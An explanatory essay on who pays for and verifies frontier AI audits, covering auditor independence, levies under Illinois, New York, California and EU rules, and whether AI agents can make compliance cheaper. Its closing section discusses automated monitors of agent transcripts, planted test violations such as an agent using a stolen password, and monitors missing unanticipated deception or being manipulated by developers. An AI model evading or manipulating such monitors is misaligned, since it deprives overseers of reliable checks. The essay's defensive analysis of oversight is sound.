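Re-checks need more adjustment for AI. If the state repeated one of five developers' audits each year, chosen at random, each developer would have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without a re-check. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would be better. The re-checkers must also be independent. The colleges in Gujarat were suitable because they audited a different class of plant and never competed for work with the auditors they checked. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute are similarly independent and could do the re-checks if developers give them access.

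The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy because two teams judging whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework may disagree in good faith, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same number. A bonus for matching the re-check would encourage auditors to guess the other team's answer. A state could still pay for accuracy on results that have a right answer, such as a model's score on a fixed test with fixed scoring rules.

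Having so few auditors may help, because a large, well-known auditor has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better reasons to be honest, but add that in the United States, even very concentrated audit markets haven't kept reporting reliable without oversight.

The bigger obstacle is that the penalties following an honest report may be too weak. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because they could lose their electricity. An Illinois developer whose auditor reports a violation risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. It faces no fine for having an inadequate framework, as long as it followed that framework. Better auditors would give the state better information, but developers might not behave much differently.

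### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several models are possible, and each gives the verifier a different reason to report favorable results.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the verifier | What the verifier gains from a favourable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Audited developer | Developer | Next year's contract, and perhaps other work |
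| Pooled levy on developers | Fund or regulator | Little, unless developers control the fund |
| Fees to a regulator | Regulator | No direct gain, but it needs the industry to keep paying |
| Taxpayers | Government | No money, but perhaps the approval of ministers who want the industry to grow |
| Insurer | Insurer | A policy it can sell, and a loss if the finding is wrong |
| Customers or investors | Customers or investors | Little, if they want the truth |
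| Philanthropists | Donor or verifier | Continued access to the developer |

Credit ratings provide some evidence on how the first row differs from the investor row. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

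Customers have trouble organising to pay for an audit because each would rather let the others fund one that all of them can read. They also care mainly about risks to themselves, so a bank might pay to learn whether a model leaks data but not whether it helps strangers make weapons. A government can partly solve the free-rider problem because it is such a large customer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public agencies require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

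An insurer has the best reason to want an accurate audit, since it pays the claim if the auditor misses something. But its interest ends at the policy limit. If a policy covers $500 million and a disaster does $10 billion of harm, the insurer bears only 5 percent of the loss. Insurers can also exclude AI risks from their policies, and some have asked regulators to let them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly and to require explicit AI coverage when they buy from frontier developers.

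Verifiers funded by donors do not need the developer's money, but they still depend on its goodwill. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's permission to publish. Donors who are worried about AI may also prefer alarming results to dull ones. Some philanthropic money could instead pay for checks on the auditors, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend.

### How other regulators raise the money

In the United States, each listed company hires and pays its own auditor, and most also pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is about $362 million, roughly 9 percent less than the year before. It divides most of the bill among listed companies in proportion to their market value, and very small companies pay nothing. The fee keeps the PCAOB out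 of Congress's annual spending fights but doesn't free it from politics, because the Securities and Exchange Commission still approves its budget.

The law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly its whole budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In the 2025 fiscal year, it had to recover about $800 million of its $944 million budget. Companies pay the same annual fee, a little over $5 million, for each operating power reactor. The commission also charges a little over $300 an hour for work on a particular licence or plant. Hourly charges make companies with difficult cases pay for the extra work, but also give companies a reason to dislike thorough reviews.

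Taxpayers fund the government bodies that test AI models, and these bodies have much smaller budgets than the nuclear regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year. Congress gave its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million in 2024, about an eightieth of what nuclear companies pay their regulator.

### Who pays under the frontier AI laws

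| | Regulator's costs | Outside audits or evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | Large frontier developers | Developer, which also chooses the auditor |
| **New York** | Large frontier developers, at least for the disclosure scheme | None required |
| **California** | Taxpayers | None required |
| **European Union** | Taxpayers | Developer under the Code of Practice; Commission when it evaluates a model |

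The Illinois General Assembly required large frontier developers to pay for their audits and to pay an annual fee to the state's emergency management agency. Each developer's fee is its "pro rata share" of what the agency expects to spend on the law that year, plus any shortfall from earlier years. A large developer that hasn't paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

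New York will also charge a fee. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers will pay a pro rata assessment towards the Department of Financial Services' cost of running the disclosure scheme, under which they file statements about their ownership and contacts. As described there, the fee has a narrower purpose than the Illinois fee, which covers the administration of the whole Act. Developers renew the New York statement every two years (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and the Illinois one every year (Illinois Act).

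These fees will probably be modest. For scale, O'Keefe and his co-author point to an earlier version of a California bill on children's chatbots, which would have created a board costing an estimated $7.5 million to $15 million a year. If Illinois spent $10 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would pay $2 million.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires an outside audit, so developers in those states decide how much outside checking to pay for. SB 53 also imposes no fee on developers, so California's taxpayers cover the cost of reading the reports.

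In Europe, the Code of Practice usually expects signatories to bring in outside evaluators, whom they pay. The AI Office is publicly funded. TNW reports that the Commission appointed 60 experts to its scientific panel in June, and adds that none of these arrangements settle who pays for the computing power that serious tests need.

Congress may also have to choose a model for audits. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits nationwide, according to the National Law Review. If the final text lets developers choose their auditors, as Illinois does, that arrangement will apply in every state.

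Illinois lets AI developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's failed system let companies do. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which helps, but auditors still have a reason to please a developer that can replace them the next year. Illinois also sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client, although Gujarat's old system did limit this.

### Dividing an $80 million levy

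The Illinois Act uses the term "pro rata" without specifying what the shares are proportional to. Suppose five developers with revenues of $40 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion, $5 billion and $0.6 billion had to fund $80 million of verification, which is close to the annual budget of Britain's institute.

| Revenue | Equal share | Share of revenue | Proportional share | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
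| $40bn | $16m | 0.04% | $42.3m | 0.11% |
| $20bn | $16m | 0.08% | $21.2m | 0.11% |
| $10bn | $16m | 0.16% | $10.6m | 0.11% |
| $5bn | $16m | 0.32% | $5.3m | 0.11% |
| $0.6bn | $16m | 2.7% | $0.6m | 0.11% |

Equal shares would cost the smallest company 2.7 percent of its revenue, 67 times the rate for the largest. Its rivals would have no similar cost, so the smallest company couldn't easily pass this on to customers, and its investors would bear it. Equal shares would also give a company with $499 million in revenue a strong reason not to reach $501 million, since crossing the threshold would cost it $13 million or more.

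Charging AI developers proportional shares seems better than charging them equal shares. The argument for equal shares is that a small developer can be as expensive to check as a large one, and the flat fee for nuclear reactors rests on similar reasoning. But the public also benefits from the checking, and a levy that keeps new companies out would leave the state with even fewer developers to compare. At 0.11 percent, a developer that passed on the whole cost would add about two cents to a $20 monthly subscription.

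With proportional shares, the largest company would pay more than half the bill, and if it left the scheme, the rate for the others would more than double. The shares would also depend on how revenue is defined. Under the state laws, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large. If a levy also counted it and the largest developer belonged to a group with $400 billion in revenue, mostly from advertising, that group would pay about 92 percent of the total. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer, but accountants could dispute which revenue qualifies.

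Profit would be a worse basis for the fee, because an AI developer that spent all its revenue on chips would pay nothing. The EU's Digital Services Act caps the supervisory fee for the largest online platforms at 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. The method for setting the fee also has to be legally sound. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act.

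### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and his co-author expect much of this expense to shrink as AI agents improve. They argue that agents will run safety evaluations, attack models to find weaknesses, watch for incidents, draft transparency reports and keep up with changes in the law, so the cost of any given rule should fall over time. They agree on this despite describing themselves as generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI.

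Automation is unlikely to make every part of compliance cheaper. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and some tests need human participants. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, software can't shorten the wait. Automation may therefore barely reduce the cost of delay, which may be the largest cost.

Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", which would put a rule into effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work. Their example is a ban on exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, wrongly clearing at most 1 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of the others. The trigger would protect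 small companies from a cost they couldn't afford. The authors admit it could also delay a rule until after the danger had arrived.

The 1 percent requirement is hard to meet. As with harmful answers, showing a failure rate of at most 1 percent takes about 300 independent tests without a failure, and there may not be 300 dangerous models in the world. Someone would also have to establish by other means that each model was dangerous, which today requires the slow, expensive work by human experts that the system is supposed to replace. The Secretary might therefore never start the law without accepting weak evidence, and the law would then depend on a tool that nobody should trust.

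O'Keefe and his co-author also suggest that using an approved system could count as evidence of compliance or earn a developer fewer inspections. They would deny these benefits to any company that fed the system false information or manipulated it. But someone would again have to catch the manipulation, and the developer knows both its own model and the checking system better than the regulator does.

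Having people check an AI's review can cost more than the review. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 long transcripts of agents' work for $300,000, and a person would need 150 hours to read each one. If people reread just 5 percent of them at $100 an hour, that adds $750,000. They could save money by reading only the passages the AI marked as important, but then they would miss whatever it failed to mark. According to TNW, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field is "using unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for too little human time.

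The state laws mostly require documents, which AI can already draft cheaply. AI will help less with verification and may even add to that work, because a regulator with a small staff will have more documents to read. More capable agents also produce more activity to monitor. According to TNW, OpenAI already uses 20 percent of its compute to monitor its own systems.

An auditor could test an automated checker more cheaply than by rereading everything. The auditor would secretly plant violations in the files, such as a log in which an agent uses a stolen password, and count how many the checker finds. If it found all of 300 varied examples, its miss rate for violations of that kind would probably be below 1 percent. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman with a similar idea, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person monitoring it reports the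 change. The method is less informative about kinds of deception that nobody thought to plant. It also works only if the developer can't find out which violations are fake, so the people who plant them should not be on its payroll.
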